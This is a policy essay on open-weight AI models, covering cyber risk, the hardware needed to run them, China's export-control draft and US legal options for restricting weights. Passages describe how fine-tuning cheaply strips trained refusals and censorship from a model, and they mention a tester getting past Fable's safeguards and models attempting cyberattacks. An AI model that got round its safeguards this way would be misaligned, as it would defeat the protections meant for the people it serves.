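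It's less clear how much extra harm has followed. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who follows open models closely, had argued that publishing the weights of Mythos Preview in April would have sped up existing cyberattacks without causing a disaster. After "Black October", a wave of disclosures of serious software flaws, Lambert largely stands by that argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) but admits to being nervous about it. Lambert points out that an attacker who finds a flaw in Firefox still has to get people to visit a page that exploits it.

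The wave of disclosures is inconclusive, because defenders disclose flaws too. Fasano and colleagues say that defenders with access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 flaws.

### The chips needed to run a model

A state that has downloaded a model's weights still needs chips to run it, and chips are much harder to copy. The first requirement is memory:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

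Developers often store each weight in 16 bits. Rounding to four bits reduces accuracy somewhat but cuts the memory needed to a quarter. A model with a trillion weights then needs 500 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone need at least seven chips (500 ÷ 80 = 6.25). Conversations in progress take up more memory.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for weights at four bits | 80-gigabyte chips, at least |
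|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 16 gigabytes | 1, or a good gaming card |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 120 billion | 60 gigabytes | 1 |
| Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 gigabytes | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 gigabytes | 18 |

Serving a whole country takes far more. If ten million people each ask for ten 500-token replies a day, the model must generate 50 billion tokens a day, or about 580,000 a second. On the rough assumption that a server with eight chips generates 5,000 tokens a second, the country needs about 930 chips for the average load and perhaps three times as many at the busiest hours. At $2 per chip-hour, even the average load costs about $16 million a year.

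Some people conclude that weights are harmless in the hands of a state without many chips, which is a reasonable argument about national chatbots and about running thousands of AI agents at once. Tse and colleagues make the narrower claim that the largest open models mostly add to the risk from well-resourced actors.

Surveillance needs much less hardware than a national chatbot. A model reads text faster than it writes it, because it can process many tokens at once when reading. Ergo uses about 55 billion parameters per token, so each token takes about 110 billion operations. Eight chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, could read about 29,000 tokens a second, or 2.5 billion a day, which is 50 million messages of 50 tokens each. A real system would be slower, partly because the model also has to write a label for each message. Even at a tenth of that speed, it could check five messages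 a day from each of a million people. Renting the eight chips would cost about $140,000 a year, and a smaller model would cost less to run.

Hacking can be cheap too, as the $1,000 attacks on Firefox show. AISI estimates that a long attack on one of its simulated networks costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far. The same amount of text costs about $85 with a closed Claude model.

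A given level of ability also requires less hardware over time. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models' performance within a year. A state with few chips may therefore have to wait for a capability, but probably not for long. A shortage of chips limits how many people a state can serve or agents it can run at once much more than it limits what a small police or hacking unit can do.

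### China, Russia and a small poor state

When Chinese labs started building on Llama in 2023, they had few models as good, so Meta's weights gave them a head start. Today an American open release adds almost nothing to China's abilities, because the best Chinese open model is about three months ahead of Ergo. But if Anthropic published the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, a closed model that leads Raschka's comparison, Chinese labs could skip at least three months of work and use their scarce chips for something else. A Chinese company's open release adds little for the Chinese government, which could probably get a private copy anyway. The main benefit is that an army unit can use the model without arranging a contract.

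Russia has fewer good alternatives. In 2025, T-pro 2.0, which is built on China's Qwen, did much better than Sber's domestically developed GigaChat 2 Max on T-Tech's test of hard Russian requests, so Chinese weights clearly added a lot then. GigaChat, which borrows some of its design from published Chinese work, has since narrowed the gap, and Russia would lose less today if it had to rely on its own models.

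No single company's next release matters much to Russia. If Moonshot stopped publishing, Yandex could turn to Alibaba or DeepSeek, and if every Chinese lab stopped, it could use Ergo. Hosted American models are better than any of these, and Russian propagandists have used them. But the FSB is very unlikely to send secret files to OpenAI, so for that work its best alternative to Chinese weights is another open model or GigaChat.

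A small, poor state has no AI labs, few chips and little chance of stealing a leading model. For ordinary office work, its best alternative to a released model is a hosted one, which it can usually buy openly. The hosted model runs on the provider's chips and is better than anything the state could download. An open release therefore adds little for such work, apart from protection against being cut off by the provider.

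By contrast, without open weights the same state's secret police would have to buy a surveillance system from a foreign company, which might learn what they were looking for, or hire many more people to read messages. A downloaded model and one rented or smuggled server could do much of the same work, so open weights may add more for them than for their counterparts in Beijing or Moscow. But they don't need the newest model for this and could keep using the weights that are already public, so withholding the next release would make little difference to them.

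## Why does China publish its strongest weights, and could it stop?

Yandex, T-Bank and the builders of K2-Think all depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish weights, and those companies need at least their government's tolerance to do so. That tolerance seems odd at first, because Beijing censors speech heavily and nobody can withdraw a model once it is published.

### What China's censors control

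China's main regulation on generative AI, issued in 2023, requires providers and users to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent content that incites subversion, harms the national image or undermines national unity (Wang, 2026, *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*). In practice, developers have to keep politically sensitive material out of the training data and filter the model's replies. A Chinese model has therefore usually had some political training before its developer publishes it.

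Someone could retrain a released model to criticise the Communist Party, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, doubts that this worries officials much, because anyone who wants to reach a large Chinese audience has to use platforms that verify identities and monitor posts. Webster adds that the most capable models can need millions of dollars of hardware. The first argument is probably sufficient on its own. The second is weaker, because CopyCop's fake newspapers show that a model small enough to run on a gaming card can write plenty of political text.

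Chinese regulators also seem less concerned than Western researchers about weapons or AI that escapes human control. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, says that people close to the regulators used "safety" to mean mainly security and information control. A model that gives approved answers on Taiwan already meets much of that standard, even if it also writes code for cyberattacks.

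### What the government and the companies gain

Chinese developers have far fewer chips than American ones. According to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power and was two years behind. Other figures suggest a smaller gap. Epoch AI estimates that China has received about a seventh as much new AI computing capacity as the United States since 2022. China's largest technology companies spent under $40 billion on AI in 2025, while the four largest American ones spent at least $350 billion, about nine times as much.

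Publishing weights helps with this shortage because users run the model on their own chips. Moonshot can gain millions of users without buying the hardware to serve them, and can keep more of its chips for training. Outside developers also adapt and improve the model. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, describes a loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements and then to more adoption. The loop exists, as Meinhardt and colleagues report that 63 percent of the new derivatives on Hugging Face in September 2025 came from Chinese models. But outside developers mostly do fine-tuning, which doesn't supply the computing power for the next pretraining run.

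Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers compete with Nvidia. Most AI software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which makes it hard for customers to switch to other chips. When a leading model's weights are public, Huawei and its smaller rivals can tune their hardware and software to run that model well. Liang told the same investors that domestic products were "rapidly dismantling" Nvidia's advantage, though it still took four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. DeepSeek could give Huawei a private copy instead, but publication reaches every chipmaker at once and creates customers who want to run the model cheaply.

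A third reason is to gain influence in developing countries. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. Graylin and colleagues list Russia, Belarus, Venezuela, Brazil and Indonesia among the reported members and note that no major Western democracy joined. Cheung and Wang compare the organization to the development bank that Beijing set up a decade earlier, except that it offers access to models instead of loans. They quote Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, who expects countries that take the models to "naturally accept" the technical standards and rules that come with them. So far there is little sign of that. The United Arab Emirates, for example, built K2-Think on Qwen and still welcomed an American-backed data-centre project.

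Chinese companies have a more immediate commercial reason to publish their weights, since many foreigners won't send their data to a Chinese server. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu (Z.AI), said in an interview that the company would not get into the American market without open models because "people just don't accept your API". An American bank that distrusts Zhipu can run the company's weights on American machines. Graylin and colleagues found that text chatbots earn little inside China and that foreign demand drives growth.

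Zhang Huibin and a colleague also argue that the government, banks and armed forces need the weights themselves, so that they can run models offline, tune them on classified data and never lose access. That is a good reason to give these institutions the weights of a model such as DeepSeek, but not to release them publicly.

These reasons don't apply equally to every company. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Earlier in 2026, Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. Webster thinks this was most likely because Alibaba has a large cloud business and wants customers to use it. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba went back to publishing weights for its top "Max" models but asked outside companies that host them for a share of their revenue. Both decisions seem to have been attempts to make the most money within limits the state had not yet tightened.

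### Kimi K3 and Xi's speech

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to *China* (2026), a briefing by the risk consultancy AKE, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and independent evaluators ranked it third among model families on several combined benchmarks, behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's best. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model.

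Moonshot had announced K3 but not yet uploaded the weights, so officials had time to intervene. On 17 July Xi Jinping opened the Shanghai conference and called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) cites a Financial Times report of 21 July that Chinese regulators were discussing export controls with AI and chip companies. The British and American testing institutes then reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. On 27 July Moonshot uploaded the full weights, a day early.

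So Beijing knew the release was coming and could have stopped it, but did not. Webster's conclusion that officials did not consider the release an unacceptable risk seems right. It is harder to show that they wanted this particular release, or that Xi's speech settled the matter. Xi's phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 national AI plan, written before large language models existed. In the same speech, he called for "security and controllability" and for better protection against loss of control. Chinese policy has long promised both development and security without ranking them, so officials could cite the speech to justify either allowing or blocking the next model's release.

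One engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights changes little, because most people lack the hardware to run these models on a threatening scale and the United States, which has the hardware, also has better models. This argument holds for large-scale use but is weaker for hacking, since a criminal group could rent the roughly 18 large chips that K3 needs.

### Proposals for tiered control

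Several Chinese legal scholars want different rules for different models. In May 2026 Chen Bing of Nankai University presented the most complete version at a discussion organised by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court. Under Chen's proposal:

- companies could release basic and general-purpose models after filing paperwork with a regulator;
- strategic and frontier models would need a security assessment and would face real export controls;
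- models that bear directly on national security would normally stay closed, with at most a limited release under strict control.

Huang Li, another scholar, would add a list of banned releases, covering any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make parts of a biological or chemical weapon, or find weaknesses in computer systems. Read literally, the second condition would ban nearly every strong programming model. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led the drafting of an unofficial model law on AI, also supports tiered rules. By late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the idea to the public.

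Officials had begun talking to companies before then. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* dates the closed-door meetings from June 2026. The Commerce Ministry led them, and the state planning agency, Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu took part. Participants discussed how to limit foreign access to the most advanced models, open and closed, including unreleased ones. According to Reuters reporting cited by Cheung and Wang, officials also raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

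Yet the heads of Chinese labs told Graylin at the July conference that they had felt no pressure to close their models. Graylin suggested three explanations: the labs did not know about the plans, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned restrictions were narrower than a general ban on open weights. The draft that followed in October mostly supports the third explanation.

### The October 2026 draft

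On 16 October 2026, the Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed additions to China's list of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) lists 40 new entries, 23 of which concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. Companies must register exports of anything in the draft from the day it appeared until the final list takes effect.

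Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft restricts exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters. K3 exceeds that threshold. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) explains that the state would also ban exports of models of any size trained on what it classes as "core data", and restrict exports of those trained on "important data".

For restricted models, the rules depend on how the technology leaves the country. The Commerce Ministry set them out in answers to journalists, which Xinhua published as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026):

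| What a Chinese company wants to do | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Keep weights online that it has already published | Outside the controls |
| Publish the weights of a restricted model | Automatic licence |
| Run the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence may apply |
| Install the model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary export licence |
| Sell access through an API, an app or a website | Outside the controls |

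Under the draft, a company would need an ordinary licence to install its next giant model for one foreign bank, but would automatically get a licence to publish the same model's weights worldwide. The bank could then install the model without seeking approval. The ministry says it wants to encourage open source, and its draft is much less strict on published weights than Chen's proposal, which would have required a security assessment.

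The first registrations went smoothly. Yuyuan Tantian reported within a week that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed their open releases and overseas licensing. People abroad had been using DeepSeek's models long before, as ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out, so only the registration was new. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 weights also went public in October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the ministries were still collecting comments.

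Other entries in the draft could be stricter. The ministries propose to ban exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and to restrict technology that helps find software flaws. If officials apply these entries only to specialised hacking tools, the rules will hardly affect open models. But GLM-5.3 can build a working cyberattack by itself, so a broad reading of the ban would stop Z.AI from publishing the model's successors.

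### Will the releases continue?

Mark Witzke, who studies American and Chinese technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) in July that once open models became nearly as dangerous as Anthropic's Mythos, China might decide, as the United States had, that they were too risky to release. Open models have arguably reached that point in hacking. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 in the British institute's tests, and Moonshot still published the model's weights.

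Webster explains the government's patience by arguing that a stronger model does not by itself threaten China. The threat would come from someone who wants to attack Chinese targets, has the skill and hardware to do it, and has lacked only a better open model. There may be few such people. A serious attack or a laboratory demonstration of a new pathogen could still change officials' minds, though they might only require cleaner training data or stronger refusals. Beijing might accept stronger refusals even though they would do little to stop a determined attacker.

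Chinese experts also told Webster that American labs, being ahead, would probably encounter any extraordinary danger first, which would give Beijing time to react. But that lead has shrunk. The best Chinese open model is now three to five months behind, so officials would have only about that long to notice a problem in America, agree on what it meant and stop a release.

Several of the other reasons for openness also depend on China being behind. A company with plenty of chips can serve its own users, and if it has the best model in the world, it can attract foreign customers without publishing the weights, as OpenAI does. Meta published Llama when it was trying to catch up and has been more cautious with its newer models. If Chinese labs caught up, their commercial reasons to publish would weaken at about the same time as the government's security worries grew.

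DeepSeek is partly state-owned and intends to keep publishing its weights, according to Graylin and colleagues. But state ownership makes that plan less secure, because it gives officials another way to change it.

Catherine Thorbecke concludes in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing isn't stopping open releases but has made clear that it can, which fits the October draft well. Even when the licence is automatic, a company must tell the ministry what it plans to publish, so officials could close a future model by refusing a licence, without needing a new system. A complete end to open release seems unlikely while the foreign ministry is promoting it abroad. It's easier to imagine the one or two largest models staying closed, or coming out months late, while companies go on publishing smaller ones.

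### What closure would mean for states that build on Chinese weights

A partial closure like this would barely affect most existing national models. Qwen3-235B, the largest Chinese model Yandex is known to have built on, has about an eighth as many parameters as the draft's threshold, and the base of T-pro 2.0 has less than a fiftieth. Future bases below the threshold might still be restricted. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the draft as aimed at top-ranked models, which might include a compact but very strong one.

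If China stopped publishing weights entirely, every downloaded copy would keep working, and the states using them would fall behind gradually. Mozilla found that the length of task a leading model can complete doubled about every 5.5 months. At that rate, if nobody else filled the gap, a state that went a year without new weights would have missed models that handle tasks about 4.5 times as long (2^(12 ÷ 5.5)) as its own can. In practice, it could switch to an American open model such as Ergo and lose a few months, along with the work it had put into tuning Qwen. A military hacking unit would notice the difference, though a translation office might not.

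In July, Alexander Vedyakhin of Sber told the Chinese outlet Sina that Russia would not lose Chinese models completely, but that access might become "more regulated". AI Alliance, a group of Russian companies that he chairs, published his comments in *Alexander Vedyakhin commented on the potential risks* (2026). He also said that the group's members had built their language models independently of foreign suppliers. That is broadly true of Sber, but the same page cites T-Bank's T-Pro as evidence of Russia's maturity, and T-Bank built that model on Qwen.

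More regulated access might suit Beijing well. The Commerce Ministry has promised easier terms for exports that serve cooperation among members of the new Shanghai organisation, which reportedly include Russia. If China stopped publishing its best models and licensed them to friendly governments instead, Russia could still get them, perhaps sooner than US allies, but it would need permission each time. Alibaba has no leverage over Yandex today because it gave the weights to everybody, whereas private licences would give Beijing that leverage.

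### Does the censorship survive modification?

As with other safeguards, a downloaded copy of a Chinese model lacks the developer's filters but keeps the refusals and approved answers it was trained to give, along with any gaps in what it learned.

The censorship trained into DeepSeek's R1 is substantial. In January 2025 the American testing company Promptfoo sent the model 1,360 prompts on subjects sensitive in China, and R1 refused about 85 percent of them.

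A month later the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer such questions. Perplexity's experts listed about 300 subjects that Beijing censors, and the company collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages and trained R1 on full, factual replies. After testing the new model on more than 1,000 examples, Perplexity reported that it answered freely and did as well as the original in mathematics and reasoning. This is modest evidence because the company tested its own product, but the result matches what the research on safety training would predict.

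The training was also cheap. R1 uses about 37 billion parameters per token. If each of the 40,000 examples had 1,000 tokens, training on all of them once took 6 × 37 billion × 40 million, or about 8.9 × 10¹⁸, operations. One H100 could do that in about six hours, for $12 at $2 an hour, though Perplexity had to spread the work over the many chips needed to hold the model. Preparing the replies must have cost far more. R1's weights probably already contained most of the facts, because fine-tuning is a poor way to add new ones. Its developers had evidently trained it to avoid discussing the Tiananmen Square killings without removing every account of them from its pretraining text.

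An outside test found traces of the old behaviour in R1 1776. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that looks for subjects a model avoids by starting the model's reply and letting it continue. On a model whose safety-training data was public, the program found 31 of 36 forbidden subjects within 1,000 prompts. When it was run on a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776, the full version showed little of the old behaviour, but a quantised copy, in which the weights are rounded, again produced refusals that matched the Communist Party's line. One likely explanation is that Perplexity's retraining had changed many weights only slightly, and rounding cancelled some of those changes. States and companies with few chips are the most likely to run rounded copies, and they could easily test the full version and then install a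 rounded one.

The same study shows that censorship can pass between models that share no weights. DeepSeek made its 70-billion-parameter version of R1 by distillation, fine-tuning an American model, Meta's Llama 3.3, on R1's replies. On sensitive Chinese subjects, the resulting model often skipped its usual reasoning and gave an approved answer. T-Tech used Qwen3-235B to write the replies in 40 billion tokens of training text for T-pro 2.0, so T-pro 2.0 could have picked up Chinese political habits from that text as well as from its starting weights.

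Developers who adapt a model for another purpose often leave its political bias in place. Wang cites the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, on a Ugandan chatbot that local developers fine-tuned from Qwen3. The chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. Its developers wanted a model that worked in local languages and may not have looked for political bias. An earlier study by the same group found that some foreign companies had tried to remove pro-Beijing bias from a DeepSeek model, not always successfully, and that others hadn't tried. These are individual cases with no success rates, so they don't show how hard the bias is to remove.

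Testers can easily find and count refusals, but a slanted answer looks like any other to a developer who doesn't know the subject. Wang also cites three European assessments in which leading Chinese models gave distorted information about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A list of 300 subjects censored in China might not include that war, and certainly wouldn't include Ugandan politics. Perplexity's method works on the subjects that someone thinks to list, so the model's political bias on other subjects may survive.

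The governments described earlier have little reason to remove all of Beijing's approved answers from a Chinese model. Russia's planned values test will check answers on the war in Ukraine against Moscow's official position, and a Chinese model that already leans that way would need less correction than an American one. Where Moscow and Beijing disagree, a Russian company can retrain the model on tens of thousands of examples, as Perplexity did, this time to replace Beijing's approved answers with Moscow's.

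## What can licences and export controls do about published weights?

Beijing's October draft would let officials stop a Chinese company from publishing its next model. American officials may have a similar power over American companies, but they have fewer options once the weights are public. A developer's licence restrains a foreign state even less.

### Licences

A licence is the developer's permission to use a model, usually with conditions. Meta's use policy for Llama 2 and later versions prohibits military work and espionage. In November 2024, days after the first reports on ChatBIT, Meta announced an exception for American national-security agencies and their contractors, which it later extended to allied governments. The ban had mattered to arms manufacturers such as Lockheed Martin, whose lawyers check licence terms, but it hadn't stopped researchers at China's Academy of Military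 Science from using Llama.

To enforce its ban on military use against China's army, Meta would first have to find out that the army was using Llama. Llama's licence sends disputes to courts in California, but American law shields foreign governments from most lawsuits. If Meta won, it would need a Chinese court to order the army to delete its copy. Meta could also end the army's licence, but that would not stop the army from running the model.

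Meta would have an even weaker case against ChatBIT's developers. They probably used the original LLaMA, which leaked online, and someone who gets a leaked copy may never have agreed to any terms. Without an agreement, Meta would have to rely on copyright. American copyright protects work by human authors, and it's unsettled whether that includes weights set by an automatic training process.

Licences work better on companies that have customers and assets within a court's reach. An American cloud company that hosts Alibaba's largest models has good reason to pay the share of revenue Alibaba asks for, because Alibaba could sue. Developers that choose permissive licences give up even this leverage. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, and Z.AI did the same with GLM-5.2. The MIT licence mainly requires users to keep the copyright notice, so a company that turns GLM-5.2 into a surveillance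 tool and sells it to a secret police force does not break the licence.

### The exclusion for published information

American export law doesn't depend on what a developer's licence permits. Under the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department can require companies to get permission before they send certain goods, software or technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs these rules.

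Export controls have a large gap for public material. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software falls outside the regulations once it has been made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is one of the listed ways to do this. So once an American company publishes a model's weights, nobody needs an export licence from Commerce to send a copy to Moscow.

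The wording may matter for licences like Meta's. MIT-licensed weights clearly qualify, since anyone may pass them on. Llama's licence lets people share the weights but attaches conditions, and lawyers could dispute whether those conditions restrict dissemination. Commerce has not treated Llama downloads as controlled exports, so the argument is mostly theoretical.

The exclusion has exceptions. Some published encryption software is still subject to export controls, as are files posted online that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun. The regulations treat such a file as close to the gun itself, because a person can load it into a machine without understanding it. Much the same is true of model weights. The Commerce Department could presumably write a similar exception for them, though people have kept sharing gun files online despite the rule.

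### The 2025 rule on closed weights

The US Commerce Department first put model weights on its control list in the last days of the Biden administration, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. The rule mostly concerned chips, but it also created a category, 4E091, for the weights of advanced closed models. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, gives the threshold as 10²⁶ training operations.

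By the arithmetic used earlier for Qwen3-32B, a training run of that size takes about 69 million hours on one H100 chip and costs about $140 million at $2 an hour. It is 14 times the computation Alibaba used to pretrain Qwen3-32B. Above the threshold, the rule worked like this:

| What an American developer wanted to do | Requirement under the diffusion rule |
|---|---|
| Send closed weights to a foreign data centre | A licence, or an exception for companies from the US and certain allies |
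| Send closed weights weaker than the best open model's | None |
| Sell access through an API or an app | No new restriction |
| Publish the weights | None |

The exception for American and allied companies didn't apply to countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. A developer would therefore have needed a licence to send a closed model to one data centre in Shanghai, but not to publish the same model for everyone in China. China's October draft also sets easier terms for publication than for a private installation.

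Commerce described exempting open weights as its general practice and cited a 2024 government report on their risks and benefits. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the exemption left most open-source AI development outside the controls.

The threshold for controlling closed models would also have risen every time someone published a better open one. National Law Review explains that developers could compare their own models with the best open model, using Commerce's guidance or technical opinions from two government bodies, or could ask Commerce to decide. If Chinese models counted in that comparison, Moonshot's latest release would by now have exempted every American closed model more than about three months old from control.

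Another part of the rule extended controls to weights produced abroad with chips made using American technology. In principle, that included closed models from Chinese labs. Moonshot could have avoided these controls by publishing its weights, as it already does.

No one ever had to comply with the rule. It took effect on 13 January 2025 with a compliance deadline of 15 May, but Commerce announced on 13 May that it was rescinding the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed it only in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that the department had never enforced it.

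### The ENFORCE Act

Some members of Congress had doubted that Commerce could legally control the export of AI models. In May 2024 four members of the House, two from each party, introduced the *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act*, or ENFORCE Act. Its main sponsor, Michael McCaul, said the department "lacks the clear legal authority to control the export of AI systems", according to WTTL's *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee*. The bill would have amended the 2018 law behind the export regulations to grant that authority.

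The bill would also have let the Commerce Department control what Americans do in connection with certain AI systems, as the law firm Baker Botts explains in *Bipartisan Coalition of House Lawmakers Introduces Legislation*. For open weights, this power could have mattered more than the power over exports. The export regulations exclude published information, but a rule about a person's conduct need not depend on whether the regulations cover the item involved. Commerce might have argued that it could forbid Americans from uploading a dangerous model or helping a foreign army adapt a published one.

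The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports (ENFORCE) Act by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May 2024. AIP's legislative tracker lists no later action, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### The order to Anthropic

Two years later, the Commerce Department acted without a new law. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its hosted models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

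According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the dispute began when a tester, reportedly Amazon, got past Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said this made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had previously used them to block chip sales to China. This one relied partly on a provision about military-intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, though the order applied to foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this mismatch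 odd and also questions whether using a hosted model is an export at all.

The doubt is about what counts as a "release". If an American company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to the foreigner's home country. But someone who sends Fable a question receives only text, not the weights. The Commerce Department wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

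The department could reply that a foreign lab can distil a hosted model by asking it enough questions. The Harvard essay counters by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, but giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export under this rule.

Another theory is that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for building a cyber weapon, are themselves controlled technology. Export controls might then cover Anthropic, which sends each answer from its servers, but they would not cover someone running a downloaded model in Moscow, because the answer never leaves the user's own machine and no American sends it.

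A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order. On 1 July, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) described the loss of trust the order had caused abroad. Commerce had reversed the order by then, which left the legal questions open.

### Could Commerce stop an open release in advance?

Suppose an American lab announces a powerful model and plans to publish the weights eleven days later, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. The exclusion for published weights wouldn't apply until the upload, so Commerce could send the lab a letter requiring a licence to export them. Rozenshtein calls weights "the cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself, so the letter would avoid the main weakness of the order to Anthropic.

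The lab could instead argue in its defence that uploading the weights to a public website publishes them, which takes them outside the regulations, so no controlled export happens. The text of the regulations supports this reading fairly well, since the general exclusion doesn't require permission before publishing. Commerce could answer that the upload is itself the export. The question is untested for model weights, and either side could win.

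In practice, the letter would probably work for at least a few weeks. Anthropic obeyed one with a weaker legal basis within hours. A lab that defied Commerce and turned out to be wrong about the law would face heavy penalties, and it couldn't undo the release.

Commerce could strengthen its legal position by adding large models to the exceptions for encryption software and gun files. It could do so quickly, since its November 2026 rule on chips took effect on the day of publication and the department accepted comments afterwards.

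The same power has no effect on Chinese releases. On 13 June, the day after the order to Anthropic, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders. An American letter to Z.AI would have had about as little effect as Meta's licence had on the Chinese army.

The administration also set up a voluntary review through an executive order of 2 June 2026, which disclaimed any licensing requirement. The review tests leading models' hacking abilities up to 30 days before release. This matters more for open models, which can't be recalled. But The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose details of the testing framework, so outsiders can't tell whether it has separate terms for open weights.

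The AI accord that President Trump signed with companies in September is also voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six American companies had agreed under it to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Several of the six publish weights, so the auditors may review open releases, but neither step restricts them.

### Chokepoints after publication

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only "at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a point where users of the weights still depend on a company or product that the government can regulate. Chips and data centres are better candidates than copies of the weights, which offer few such points.

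With its November 2026 rule, the US Commerce Department is trying to use export licences to restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in other countries. Companies that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips had been able to rent time on them abroad. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will sell a significant amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already sell to such customers have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. The rule also requires licences to export these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on, though American-owned data centres there can usually avoid this requirement.

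These measures make it harder to train a new model or to serve an existing one to millions of people. They would do much less to limit surveillance, which needs far fewer chips. A police unit that rented eight chips would be unlikely to count as a significant customer, and it could also buy them on the grey market.

Download sites are a weaker point of control. Congress could presumably require Hugging Face, an American company, to remove a model, but a foreign ministry could still download a copy from ModelScope, Alibaba's model library.

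The early 2025 Just Security article *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* considers whether developers could check who downloads a model and refuse users from certain countries. It concludes that this would end open access without stopping rivals from getting the model, since they could steal the weights or use an intermediary. Smugglers already use intermediaries to obtain chips, and a file is far easier to pass on than a server.

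### Are weights speech?

The US First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people get permission before they publish. Requiring an export licence for open weights would be such a rule if weights are speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether they are.

Courts faced a similar question about encryption in the 1990s, when the US government required licences to publish encryption programs online. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges found that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was speech. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling. In 2000 another appeals court also gave source code some protection, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

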